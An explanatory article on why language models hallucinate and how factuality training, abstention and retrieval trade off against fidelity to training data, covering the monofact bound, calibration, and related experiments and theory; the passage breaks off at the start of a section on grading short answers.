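# How Training for Factuality and Retrieval Affect a Language Model's Fidelity to Its Training Data

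## What does it mean for a language model to be faithful to its training data?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, such as web pages, books and computer code, adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) until its probabilities fit that collection. This first stage is called pretraining, and it produces the base model. Few people use a base model directly. Companies give it further training, called post-training, so that it answers questions, follows instructions and produces fewer hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Many products also fetch documents for the model to use when it answers.

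Pretraining teaches a model to produce text that resembles its training data, while later training steps teach it, among other things, to say what is true. These goals agree where the data is true and complete, but may conflict elsewhere. How much fidelity to its original data a model loses when developers make it more accurate therefore depends on how we define fidelity, and there are several reasonable definitions.

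### What pretraining optimises

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Chuang (2026), in *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models*, sets out the standard formula, in which the probability of a text x is a product with one factor for each token:

P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

A language model computes the probability of a text by multiplying together the probability of each token given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the weights to raise the logarithm of this product on real text. This is the same as lowering the cross-entropy loss, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) writes as the average of −log q(x) over texts x from the training distribution, where q(x) is the probability the model gives x.

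A prompt may continue in several ways in the training data, with frequencies p₁, p₂ and so on. If the model gives these continuations probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, its average loss on the prompt is −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ. This equals the entropy of the data, which the model cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between data and model, which is never negative and is zero only when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies exactly. Whether a continuation is true affects the loss only through how often people wrote it.

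Kalai and colleagues treat pretraining as density estimation, the task of estimating a probability distribution from samples. A model can fail at this task without making any errors. For example, a model that answers every prompt with "I don't know" and one that recites random passages from an error-free corpus both avoid false statements, but they estimate the distribution of language poorly. Conversely, a model that fits its data well will produce some falsehoods even when the data contain none, for statistical reasons that Kalai and colleagues explain.

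Actual networks only approximate the optimum, and the approximation might favour truth because true statements tend to fit together. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on small models trained from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copies frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct one 59.0%, measured against every error that could have occurred. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, just below half because the false solutions were slightly shorter. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, models gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs,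 and when it supplied 80%, they did so in 90% of pairs. One false rule of a different design did lose ground to the truth, and models of this size are weak evidence about commercial ones. Still, in most of the conditions, next-token training by itself did nothing to remove a falsehood that always took the same form.

### Post-training and retrieval

Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on a much smaller set of examples, usually prompts paired with the responses developers want. The loss is the same but the data is different, so the model moves towards the frequencies of the new set, and its probabilities for everything else may also shift.

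Preference training starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has judged one answer better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model that predicts these judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Kalai and colleagues credit both methods with reducing hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

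In reinforcement learning, the model generally generates its own answers, which are scored with a reward, such as a predicted human judgement or a comparison with a known solution. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, typically the model before this stage. The reward covers only what the grader examines. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that in samples of written-out reasoning that ended in a correct answer, up to 55% of the sentences were hallucinated, depending on the model.

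Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) does not change the model's weights. A search system looks for documents relevant to the user's question and places them in the prompt. The model can then draw on both the documents and its parametric knowledge, the information stored in its weights. These sources may disagree, and Chuang notes that models often ignore or contradict the retrieved text even when it is correct.

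### Three senses of fidelity

Distributional fidelity is how closely the frequencies of a model's outputs match those in its training data, and is the sense closest to the cross-entropy loss. Content fidelity is how much of the information in the data a model can still state correctly. A model could have high content fidelity even if it put everything in new words and in quite different proportions. Textual fidelity is the extent to which a model's phrases appear in the training data or can be traced to it.

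A language model can repeat wording from its training data and still be wrong. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) had language models write Python programs and checked the packages that the programs imported against the official index. They then searched pretraining corpora for the names of the nonexistent packages. For OLMo, whose training data are public, 28 of the 73 names appeared verbatim. For Llama-3-70B, 21 of 29 did, though the search used a public web corpus as a substitute because the model's training data are undisclosed. Some of the names came from files in someone's own project and others from functions within a real package, so they made sense in their original context but did not refer to actual packages.

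### A festival with two founding dates

Suppose that the training data contain 100 passages about the origins of a local festival. Seventy give the year 1901, which is false, twenty give 1910, which is true, and ten describe the year as unknown. We ask several systems "In what year did the festival begin?" a hundred times each. In the table, the distance from the data is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's share of the passages and its share of the system's responses. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

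| System | 1901 (false) | 1910 (true) | No year | Distance from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples in proportion to the data | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Always gives the most frequent answer | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Trained for truth | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Trained to abstain when unsure | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.9 |
| Repeats a retrieved page that gives 1901 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Repeats a retrieved page that gives 1910 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.8 |

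Pretraining trains a model to sample each answer in proportion to how often it appears in the data. A model that does this has a loss of 0.80 on the year, using natural logarithms. A model that put 98% on the true year and 1% on each alternative would have a loss of 3.69, so further pretraining on these passages would push it back towards the falsehood. The proportional sampler is wrong 70 times in 100, but it produces the true year one time in five, so anyone who asked repeatedly would learn that the sources disagree.

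The system that always gives the most frequent answer may be the same network with a different setting. Developers can let a model sample from its probabilities or have it always output the likeliest continuation, and the second setting turns a falsehood given 70% of the time into one given every time. This happens only because the false passages all give the same year. If they had been spread across seventy different years, 1910 would have been the most frequent answer and the same setting would have made the system right every time. Krestnikov points to this effect in the mathematics experiments, where a correct answer could rank first without any gain in its own probability because the errors were spread across different answers.

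Training for truth moves the system a distance of 0.8 from its data. Its content fidelity may well have risen anyway, because the correct information in the twenty passages now reaches the user every time. To check whether the system has lost other information, we can ask it what most accounts of the festival claim. If it can still report that they give 1901, it has kept the information about its sources. Otherwise, a historian of the festival would have reason to prefer the base model.

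Abstention, or declining to answer, needs a rule for when to decline. Kalai and colleagues propose stating in the prompt that the model should answer only if it is more than t confident, and that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. The following scores assume that the model's confidence matches the data, though post-training may disturb this match. When t is 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points, so answering 1901 has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and the model should decline. When t is 0.5, a mistake loses 1 point, so the expected score is 0.4 and the model should give the false year. Declining avoids a false statement, but the user then gets no benefit from the twenty correct passages. The resemblance between "I don't know" and the ten passages without a year is also rather superficial, since "I don't know" describes the model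 and "the year is unknown" describes the historical record. If these count as different answers, the distance from the data rises from 0.9 to 1.

The system that repeats a page is as accurate as the page. It has complete textual fidelity to that page, but its textual fidelity to the training data depends on whether the page is in that data. The page could be one of the hundred passages or something that appeared last week. If the page gives the true year, the system gives the same answers as a model trained for truth, but its weights have not changed, and without the page it gives answers at the old frequencies again.

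The ranking of these systems depends on what they are compared with. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses the same total variation distance but measures it from an ideal predictor that represents correct reasoning. If that predictor always gives 1910, the system trained for truth has a distance of 0 and the faithful sampler has a distance of 0.8, the reverse of their positions in the table.

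### Where false answers come from

The festival's 1901 is an error caused by false data, since the model learned what the corpus contains. The best-known early demonstration of this cause is *TruthfulQA*, for which Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. They tested GPT-3 and other models of the time, and used the term imitative falsehoods for false answers with a high likelihood on the training distribution. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but uninformative reply, and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for a human participant, and the largest models in a family were generally the least truthful. Larger models may have done worse because they imitate their training data better, or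 because the questions exploited some unrelated weakness of large models, since Lin and colleagues had selected many of them by testing them on the largest GPT-3. The benchmark reveals little about current systems, because Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found in *HalluLens* that it had leaked into training data and that some of its reference answers were wrong.

If all hundred passages are removed, a model that still names a year, such as 1907, has only the general pattern of founding dates to go on. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their standard example of such missing data, because no rule connects a person's name with a date, and a model that was not trained on the fact cannot work it out. Ravichander and colleagues found errors of this sort when they asked models about supposedly famous meetings between historical figures whose lifetimes did not overlap. For the invented meetings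 they traced, the two names rarely appeared in the same document in the pretraining corpora they searched, so the stories are unlikely to have come from the data.

The remaining cause is failure to recall. If all hundred passages give 1910, a model might complete each one correctly but still be unable to say which festival began that year. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it given the text that originally preceded it, and as known if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed on about a quarter to a third of them without intermediate reasoning, and on 11–12% with it.

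Models had the most trouble recalling rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly as many of the facts from little-read pages (94.5%) as from popular ones (99.5%), but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, against 84.6% of the popular ones. Nearly all models also found reverse questions harder than direct ones, but not when they could pick the answer from multiple-choice options, which suggests that they had stored the association. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in pretraining, so models may store facts from other sources less consistently. It is also unclear whether the facts were hard for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro to recall from the start or became so in post-training, because their base models were not tested.

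*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It reserves "confabulation" for false narratives that fill a gap in knowledge, and uses "semantic illusion" for a wrong answer from a model that, with the same weights, can correctly answer the same question or an equivalent one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a possible mechanism, in which a model follows a frequent pattern in its data when the prompt calls for something more specific.

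The causes can overlap. Ravichander and colleagues sort errors by whether the data contained the correct fact, a false one or neither, and they allow that the correct and false facts may both be present, as they are for the festival. Some errors fit none of these categories, such as miscounting the letters of a word, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to a model poorly suited to the task. The cause of an error still matters for how fixing it affects fidelity. Training away a widespread misconception moves the model further from the frequencies of its data. Better recall increases one kind of fidelity by bringing out more of the data's content. When the data contain nothing on the question, abstaining loses none of their content.

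### Contradicting the prompt and contradicting the world

A statement can also be wrong relative to the text in the prompt. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a prompt stating that Google was founded in 2001. A model that answers 1998 is factually correct but unfaithful to the prompt. The literature generally calls this kind of error an intrinsic hallucination. It is frequent even in capable models. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 unsupported statements in summaries from their better-performing models and found that 83 came from mishandling the source text and 17 from adding an outside fact.

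The meaning of "extrinsic" hallucination is less settled. Kalai and colleagues use the term for output that contradicts the training data or external reality. Bang and colleagues use it only for output that is inconsistent with the training data, and treat correctness about the world as a separate matter, factuality. Under their definition, a model whose training data end in 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating if it says the latest Summer Olympics were held in Tokyo. The festival sampler's answer of 1901 is not a hallucination under that definition either, since seventy passages support it, but it is one under the ordinary definition of hallucination as a plausible falsehood.

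*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every definition of hallucination specify a reference world, the part of that world the model can see, and a policy for resolving conflicts between sources. A hallucination is then any observable claim that is false in the reference world under that policy. For a summary, the reference world is the source document, and outside knowledge may not override it. For a question without documents, it is the actual world. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) needs an explicit policy because a retrieved page and the model's parametric knowledge may both bear on the answer. Suppose the page gives the year of an event as 1901 and the system answers 1910, which is the true year. The answer is a hallucination if the policy puts retrieved text first, but correct if it puts the historical record first.

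## Why does a model that matches its training data still state falsehoods?

The festival sampler gave the year 1901 because most of its sources did. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) excludes such source errors by assuming that every training document is true. It proves that a model that fits these documents well will still generate certain kinds of falsehood, at a rate one can estimate by counting facts in the documents.

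Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no rule. One of their examples is a report that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday because of the good reviews. People often post sentences like this, so a model that predicts text well has to treat them as likely. This is useful in a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna". But when the same model writes whole sentences, most of the reports about lunch that it hasn't copied from its training data will be false.

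### The monofact bound

Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one such statement and that the documents are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Let p(y) be the probability that a new document states y, and g(y) the probability that the model states y when it generates without a prompt. A statement y counts as true if p(y) > 0 and as a hallucination otherwise. False statements must also greatly outnumber true ones. This holds for statements about lunches, because each real lunch has a vast number of possible variants.

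The most important assumption is regularity, which means that the training documents give no clue about which unseen statements are true. This assumption fails if people's habits are predictable. For example, a model could learn that someone eats the same soup at the same desk every day, and it would then be right about days that no document mentions.

The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of documents. Suppose ten documents each report one lunch. One lunch appears four times, another three times, and three others once each, so the monofact rate is 3/10.

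The monofact rate estimates the missing mass, the probability that a new document will state a fact absent from the sample. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If one document is removed from the sample, its fact is new to the rest only if it appears once in the full sample. The monofact rate is therefore the share of documents whose fact is absent from all the others. A fact of probability pᵢ is absent from n independent documents with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, while the expected monofact rate is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The two are close in a large sample because the extra factor of 1 − pᵢ is nearly 1 for rare facts, and a large sample almost never misses a common one.

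Calibration to the data is a weaker requirement than matching the data exactly. Sort all statements into groups, so that the model gives every statement in a group the same probability. The model is calibrated if the average of p in each group equals that shared probability. If it gives two lunches 0.01 each when their true probabilities are 0.015 and 0.005, it is calibrated on this pair although it has both of them wrong. Miscalibration is the total variation distance between g and a version of p averaged within the groups:

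Mis(g, p) = ½ Σ | p(B)/|B| − g(y) |

Here the sum runs over all statements y, B is the group that contains y, p(B) is the group's total probability under p, and |B| is the number of statements in it. The theorem itself uses bins of statements with similar probabilities. With probability at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ false statements) − 7/√n

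where n is the number of documents. The reasoning starts from the unseen statements taken together. A calibrated model gives them about as much probability as they have under p, which is the missing mass. Nothing in the training data separates the true ones from the false, and almost all of them are false. Nearly all of that probability therefore falls on hallucinations.

Suppose that a million documents report lunches and that 200,000 of the lunches appear only once. The monofact rate is then 0.20. If the model's miscalibration is 0.05, the floor on its hallucination rate is 0.15 before the two corrections. With a million false lunches for each true one, the first correction is 0.0003 and the second is 0.007, so the floor is about 0.143. The first correction can be much larger. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the first correction is 0.82 and there is no floor.

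The 200,000 lunches serve only to estimate how much the sample left out, so the floor would stay the same even if the model memorised all of them. They are not themselves the statements that the model gets wrong.

Kalai and Vempala also apply the bound to separate kinds of fact. If half of all lunch posts report something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes. Few article and book titles appear only once, since authors and publishers repeat them in CVs, indexes and web pages. A model therefore has no statistical need to invent references, and Kalai and Vempala suspect other causes, such as limited capacity. The theorem also gives no reason for errors in arithmetic, which follows rules. For the facts it does cover, collecting more data may not help much, because word frequencies and similar quantities often follow power laws, where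 a constant share of items tends to appear exactly once however large the sample grows.

Kalai and Vempala showed that the lower bound on the hallucination rate cannot be raised in general, by constructing an almost perfectly calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate. The model divides a total probability equal to the monofact rate evenly among unseen statements, and divides the rest evenly among the facts in its training data. It would be a very poor language model, because it makes the best-known fact as likely as the most obscure one. Calibration alone therefore does little to ensure that a model matches the distribution of its training data.

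### Generating and judging

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues, a group that includes both Kalai and Vempala, derived the bound again from a result about errors of any kind. They compared generating a valid response with the easier task of judging whether a given response is valid. The test for the judge consists half of valid responses, drawn from the training distribution, and half of false responses, drawn uniformly at random. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a response if its own probability for that response is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false responses, and otherwise rejects it. If |V| is the number of valid responses,

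error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − calibration gap

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a false response, and the misclassification rate is how often it misjudges whether a response is true. The calibration gap is the difference between the total probability the model gives to accepted responses and their total probability in the training distribution.

Suppose the judge accepts a share a of the false responses. Each of these has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates one of them with a probability of at least a. Suppose the judge also rejects valid responses that make up a share b of the training distribution. If the calibration gap is zero, the rejected responses together have probability b under the model too. The valid ones among them account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and the rest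 must fall on false responses. The error rate is therefore at least a + b − |V|/|E|. Since a and b are the judge's error rates on the two halves of the test, the misclassification rate is their average, and a + b is twice that rate.

In the lunch example, the best available judge accepts the facts in the training data and rejects everything else. It correctly rejects every false lunch, but it also rejects the true lunches missing from the training data, which have a probability of about 0.20. Its misclassification rate is therefore 0.10, and doubling this gives the monofact rate again.

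Kalai and colleagues also explain why pretraining should make the calibration gap small. They consider multiplying the probabilities of all accepted responses by a common factor, then rescaling so that all probabilities sum to one. The gap equals the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to this factor, measured where the factor equals 1. If the gap is not zero, some small change in the factor would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. Any network flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment should therefore end up with a small gap.

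The newer version of the bound allows for prompts and for training data that sometimes contain "I don't know". It is also much tighter for birthdays, because the correction for the number of wrong answers is now 2/364, or about 0.005. A separate correction for sample size is larger than before, at about 0.015 for a hundred million training examples. If 20% of the examples state a birthday that appears only once, a calibrated base model should give a false date nearly 20% of the time or more. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. This illustrates the problem but does not test the bound, which applies to base models and to rates over many people.

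The general result also covers errors that missing facts don't cause. A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability after either prompt, and the same is true of "his mind". If the two prompts are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. More data would not help, but a better model would.

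### What abstention changes

Kalai and colleagues do not regard hallucination as inevitable. A system could combine a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, so by the bound its calibration gap must be large. In the extreme case, a model always says "I don't know". If the training dialogues answer 90% of questions and reply "I don't know" to the rest, the model gives that reply a probability of 1, compared with 0.1 in the data. The gap is 0.9, which is large enough that the bound no longer implies a minimum error rate above zero.

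Partial abstention causes a smaller loss of fidelity. Suppose the lunch model starts perfectly calibrated, with a hallucination rate of 0.20, and developers train it to decline most of the times it would have invented a lunch. If the rate falls to 0.05, miscalibration must have risen to at least about 0.15. The model loses only distributional fidelity, since it can still state every lunch in its training data. Whether developers gain from such training depends partly on how benchmarks score an abstention.

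Kalai and Vempala cite GPT-4 as an example of this tradeoff, since OpenAI reported that post-training had reduced both its hallucination and its calibration. They acknowledge that OpenAI measured calibration on answers to multiple-choice questions, not on the frequencies of generated statements. The report therefore supports the theorem only indirectly.

### Repeated facts and added noise

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025; final version February 2026), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship on models small enough to control completely. They took facts from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. For each model, they drew 10,000 facts with replacement and varied the monofact rate by changing how unevenly the facts repeated. They then trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. Such a model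 hallucinates by joining pieces of different facts, for example by following a director's name with the genre of another film by the same director.

The hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50% as the monofact rate went from 0 to 100%. These results can be consistent with the theoretical lower bound on hallucination because miscalibration, which lowers the bound, rose along with the monofact rate. At a monofact rate of 100%, a hallucination rate of 50% is compatible with the bound only if miscalibration is at least about 0.5. Miao and Kearns did not treat the bound as an equation because they found that the coefficients varied considerably between models and datasets.

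They computed miscalibration with Kalai and Vempala's formula, but they described calibration as agreement between a model's rating of statements and the proportion that are factual. This describes confidence calibration, which is a different quantity. A fact that appears in one document out of a million should have a generation probability of about one in a million, even if the model is certain that it is true.

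Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating a random subset of the training examples. In the bigram models, repeating 312 examples, about 6% of the training set, halved hallucination in some cases. Repeating every example equally had no effect because the relative frequencies stayed the same.

For a more realistic test, they fine-tuned four older language models on 10,000 invented biographies, each with seven details such as a birth date, a home town and an employer. In T5-Small, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training, and hallucination fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions about the biographies stayed roughly level after the change, while it kept rising slowly under ordinary training. The repeated examples made up about a third of the text in that stage, so the change to the data was larger than 5% suggests.

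The effect of repetition depended on its timing and the type of network. Late repetition reduced hallucination in both T5 models, which use separate parts of the network to read the input and write the output, but increased it in both GPT-2 models, whose decoder-only design is closer to that of most current chatbots. Early repetition reduced hallucination in the GPT-2 models by 8–10%, and repetition at both stages had little or no effect in any model. The 40% figure is therefore a best case and not a reliable guide to how a modern system would behave.

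Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition works by making the model overconfident about the chosen facts, which leaves less probability for uncertain combinations. They warn that it may also make the model mention those facts too often. The model then invents somewhat less, but it represents less faithfully how common its facts are.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, September 2026) used a similar design and found a smaller benefit. The study built bigram models from 200 statements about who ate which food where, drawn from 2,000 true statements among 25,000 possible ones. Repeating some of the training facts ten times reduced hallucination only modestly, and the reduction did not grow steadily with the number of facts repeated. The paper studies differential privacy, which protects personal data by limiting how much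 any single example can affect a model, usually by adding random noise during training. Adding more noise to the bigram models' counts increased hallucination. The noise gave some probability to word pairs that had never occurred together, and most of the resulting statements were false.

Larger models showed the same tendency. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on Wikipedia articles and had it write articles from their titles. They then automatically split the text into single claims and checked each against the original article. For articles about AI, the average share of supported claims was 37.7% without privacy protection, 33.8% with moderate protection and 31.6% with stricter protection, though the drop from 37.7% to 33.8% was not statistically significant. VaultGemma, a model pretrained entirely with differential privacy, scored 43.2% on the same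 topics, against 51.9% for a comparable model trained without it. The private versions of GPT-J also spread their next-token probabilities over more candidates.

Strict privacy can make repetition useless. In a separate test without noise, a pretrained GPT-2 model learned invented facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. Under the two strictest privacy settings, it learned none, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes. This suggests that the noise reduces content fidelity as well as calibration.

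### Why miscalibration is no remedy in itself

Repetition and noise both move a model away from its data, but they had opposite effects on hallucination. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a lower bound, or floor, on the hallucination rate. More miscalibration lowers the floor, but the actual rate may rise or fall. The following models all share the same training documents, with a monofact rate of 0.20 and a fact in every document. The floor ignores the two small corrections.

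| Model | Miscalibration | Floor | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every possible statement the same probability | 0 | 0.20 | Nearly 1 |
| Kalai and Vempala's construction | About 0 | About 0.20 | About 0.20 |
| Recites training documents at random | At least about 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Always says "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always states the same false lunch | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last two models are equally miscalibrated, but one never hallucinates and the other always does. The first model is perfectly calibrated but almost always wrong.

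A model's tendency to state falsehoods depends on how much probability it gives to statements outside its training data, which Das and Srivastava (2026) call the innovation rate in *Innovation*. A model that never innovates cannot hallucinate if its training data are all true. They proved that nearly all innovation is hallucination under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions of regularity and many more falsehoods than facts. If there are a million unseen statements for every fact, then with 99% probability at least 99.99% of the innovation rate falls on false statements. A model that spreads this probability widely would put most of it on falsehoods because they are so numerous, while one that concentrates it on a few unseen statements would have no basis for choosing the true ones.

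Miscalibration therefore reduces hallucination when it takes probability away from unseen statements, as repetition does when it works. Added noise gives unseen statements more probability. Das and Srivastava also tested the connection on simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. The share of new texts in each model's output closely tracked the share that human and AI judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, so this is weak evidence about factual errors. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on truth, which their theory leaves out, might let a model innovate and still hallucinate less.

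### Producing everything valid and nothing else

Reciting the training data avoids hallucination, but a useful model must also produce valid text that nobody has written before. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked whether a model given an endless supply of examples could eventually produce all of the valid text and none of the invalid text. They built on a setting called language generation in the limit, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced earlier that year. A "language" here is an infinite set of valid strings, which one can think of as the true statements. The generator has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages and receives examples from one of them without being told which.

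A generator is consistent if the probability that it can produce an invalid string or repeat a training example goes to zero as the number of examples grows. It has breadth if the probability that it can produce every valid string outside its training sample goes to one. A generator with both properties would eventually be able to produce all the valid strings outside its training sample and nothing else.

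This is possible for some lists of candidates but not for others. Suppose the strings are whole numbers, all negative numbers are valid, and positive numbers are valid either up to some unknown limit or without limit. After many examples, the largest number so far is 50. If 50 is the limit, a consistent generator must eventually stop producing 51, but if there is no limit, a generator with breadth must produce 51 and every number after it. The examples fit both cases, and waiting for more may not show which one is true. If there is no limit, large numbers may be so rare that the generator settles on 50 as the limit long before 51 appears, and later makes the same mistake at 51 or 60. A generator could avoid all errors by producing only negative numbers, but it would omit every positive one.

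Kalavasis and colleagues proved that this difficulty is general by relating it to the older problem of identifying a language from valid examples alone. Gold and Angluin had found that this is impossible for most interesting collections of languages. If a generator had both consistency and breadth for such a collection, one could identify the right language by testing which strings the generator can produce and comparing them with the candidate languages. That would contradict the earlier result. The proof requires that a computer can determine whether the generator can produce a given string. This holds for any system that produces text one token at a time with a finite amount of computation for each, including a language model connected to a code interpreter. Later work extended the impossibility result to generators without this property.

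The problem becomes solvable if the generator gives up breadth. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that consistent generation is possible for every countable collection of languages, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. But their algorithm narrows its output over time, and may end up producing only a tiny part of the language. Requiring slightly less breadth does not help much. Kalavasis and colleagues let generators omit a finite number of valid strings, and found the same impossibility for generators whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing.

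Adding negative examples, which are strings labelled as invalid, makes consistency and breadth achievable together for every countable collection. In the case of the whole numbers, a single label marking 51 as invalid would settle the limit. The general proof uses Gold's finding that such labels make every countable collection identifiable. Kalavasis and colleagues add that the probability of failure falls exponentially with the number of examples. The rate depends on the distribution of the examples, so the theorem does not give a number of examples that is enough in every case.

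They see this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback, which also marks some outputs as bad. The analogy is reasonable but loose. The theorem assumes an unlimited supply of correct labels, but human judges compare a limited number of answers, make mistakes and often reward qualities other than truth. It shows that an algorithm with such labels could achieve both properties, but it does not cover RLHF or any other method developers use.

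### How much breadth can remain

Later papers replaced the all-or-nothing definition of breadth with a measure of how much of the language a generator covers. In earlier work, Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei had ranked the strings of a language, for example by importance, and asked what share of the first n strings the generator eventually produces as n grows. For every countable collection of languages, a generator can stop making errors and still cover at least half of the language. Half is the best possible in general because the generator produces one new string for each example it receives, so an opponent who chooses the examples can present about half of the strings before the generator can produce them.

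A generator might cover half of a language overall and still produce almost nothing on some topics. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) place the strings on a line or in a space and require good coverage in every sufficiently large region. Under this stricter measure, the best guaranteed coverage can be anywhere from one half down to zero, depending on the collection of candidate languages. On a line, a single generator can achieve the best value for every candidate language at once. With two or more dimensions this may be impossible, and achieving the best value for one language may mean doing worse on another. These guarantees assume the least favourable order of examples, so they do not predict which topics a real model would leave out. Measuring how varied models' answers are can address that more directly.

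In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied whether a generator can gain breadth if it keeps making errors forever at a limited rate. For countable collections these errors are unnecessary, because an error-free generator can already reach the optimal breadth of one half. A generator can handle some larger, uncountable collections only if it keeps making errors, though their share of its outputs tends to zero. For others, no amount of hallucination provides any breadth. In their basic setting a generator may also repeat itself, so a low error rate can be misleading. A generator that repeats a few true statements many times and rarely repeats a false one could have few errors among its outputs but many among its distinct statements.

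The tradeoff between errors and breadth returns if the generator must cover the language on time. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) reports strong impossibility results for generators that must achieve timely breadth without errors. Allowing occasional hallucinations makes timely breadth possible, and a generator can minimize these errors but not eliminate them.

### From the theorems to real models

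The results on generation in the limit are the furthest from practice. They concern which strings a generator can produce at all, and ordinary language models give every string some positive probability. By the strict definition, such a model is never consistent, even if it would produce a falsehood only once in a billion answers. The definition doesn't distinguish that model from one that is wrong a third of the time, though the difference matters greatly to users. The theorems also allow unlimited examples and computation. They are mainly relevant to what valid examples alone can teach, and they give a reason to expect that information about errors would help.

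The monofact bound concerns rates and so comes closer to practice, but it is hard to apply to a commercial model. One would need to sort an enormous corpus into separate facts, count them and estimate how often the model generates each. Kalai and Vempala note that this measure of calibration is computationally intractable for many models, because there are so many ways to word a fact. Real documents also contain several overlapping facts, so an unseen statement may follow from a seen one. If a document says that someone had lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday, it follows that they have eaten there at some point. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that such complications could make the true minimum hallucination rate lower than their bound. Errors in the training data and unfamiliar prompts would tend to increase hallucination.

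For post-trained models, the bound is most useful as a statement about fidelity. If a model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts is below the monofact rate, its output frequencies must differ from the data's by at least roughly the gap between the two rates. The bound does not determine what the model does when it would otherwise have invented a fact. It could abstain more often, repeat well-known facts or, with feedback from outside the corpus, state truths that the corpus lacked.

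Many factual errors may also be unrelated to missing mass. For example, Calderon and colleagues measured failures to recall facts that the models had already encoded, and the bound does not explain those failures.

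## How is a fall in hallucination measured, and what can the measure hide?

Researchers measure hallucination by giving a commercial model a fixed set of questions or writing tasks and grading the output, because nobody can count every fact it might invent when it writes freely. When a developer reports that hallucination has fallen, it usually means the model made fewer errors on such a test. The model may have learned or recalled more, but it may also just be saying less.

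### Grading short answers

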